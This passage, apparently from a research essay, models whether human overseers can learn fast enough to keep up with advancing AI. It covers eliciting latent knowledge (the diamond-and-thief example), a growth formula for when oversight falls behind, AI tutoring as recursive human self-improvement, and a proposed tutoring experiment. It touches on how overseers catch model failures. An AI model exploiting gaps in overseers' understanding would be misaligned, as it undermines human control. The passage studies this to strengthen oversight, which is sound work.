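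Christiano and colleagues want a procedure that people could in principle use to recognize the right match for any model they might receive, rather than just hoping the match would be obvious. That is reasonable for anyone who wants a guarantee, but an organization that already has overseers can benefit from less. A new concept that helps them catch one more kind of failure is worth teaching even if they still miss others.

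If researchers did build a reliable reporter, overseers would also have less to learn. If they learned from it that the diamond was no longer in the room, they could reject the plan without understanding how the thief had removed it. In the pace model, this would reduce R0, and perhaps g, instead of making people learn faster.

### Can human learning keep speeding up?

The model has so far included only a one-time improvement in learning. If people's capacity to learn also grew exponentially, at a rate s, the team would fall behind after

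T = ln(nh / (τR0)) / (g − s)

as long as s was smaller than g. With need doubling every year and learning speed doubling every two years, the team of ten would keep up for four years instead of two. If s was at least as large as g, a team that could keep up at the start would never fall behind.

Kim and colleagues propose that models should teach people about the models themselves, which could produce this kind of growth if each new model was a better teacher than the last. Northcutt and colleagues describe a more ambitious possibility they call recursive human self-improvement, in which a teaching technology makes people more capable, and they use their new abilities to improve the technology and get more out of it. This is a human counterpart to AI systems that build better AI systems.

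They set three conditions for it. The technology has to improve people's abilities, those people have to become better at using it, and their better use has to lead to consistent further gains. Their GRE tutoring trial tested only the first condition, over a single hour, and found that people learned.

Evidence from tutoring software makes the second condition doubtful. If knowing more made students much better at learning from the software, those who started out knowing more should have had much higher learning rates, but Koedinger and colleagues found that learning rates varied little. The reanalysis weakens that evidence, which also concerns only knowledge of a school subject. Learning how to question an AI tutor well, or how to notice one's own confusion, might help people more.

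Even if people meet the third condition, their gains could shrink with each round of tutoring. Suppose the first round raises someone's learning speed by 20% of its original level, the second by 10%, the third by 5% and so on. The total increase never exceeds 40%. If the amount people need to learn doubles every year, a 40% increase delays the shortfall by about six months. To keep pace, people would need gains that do not shrink and that come often enough to match the growth in what they have to learn.

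Better AI models may not automatically produce those gains. Northcutt and colleagues expect AI tutoring to improve as models do, but in their trial GPT-5.5 Pro cost 20 times as much as Gemini 3.5 Flash and produced about the same improvement. If the learner's own practice takes up most of the time, a more capable model can't save much of it.

Researchers could test the second condition by giving a random half of a group several weeks of lessons with an AI tutor while the other half did something else. Everyone would then use the same tutor to learn an unrelated subject and take a test on it without help. Both groups would need some practice with the tutor's controls beforehand, so that familiarity with them could not explain the result. If the first group learned more per hour, its earlier lessons would have made it better at using the technology. Repeating this with new subjects over a year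 or two would show whether the advantage grew, held steady or faded, which would give a first estimate of s.
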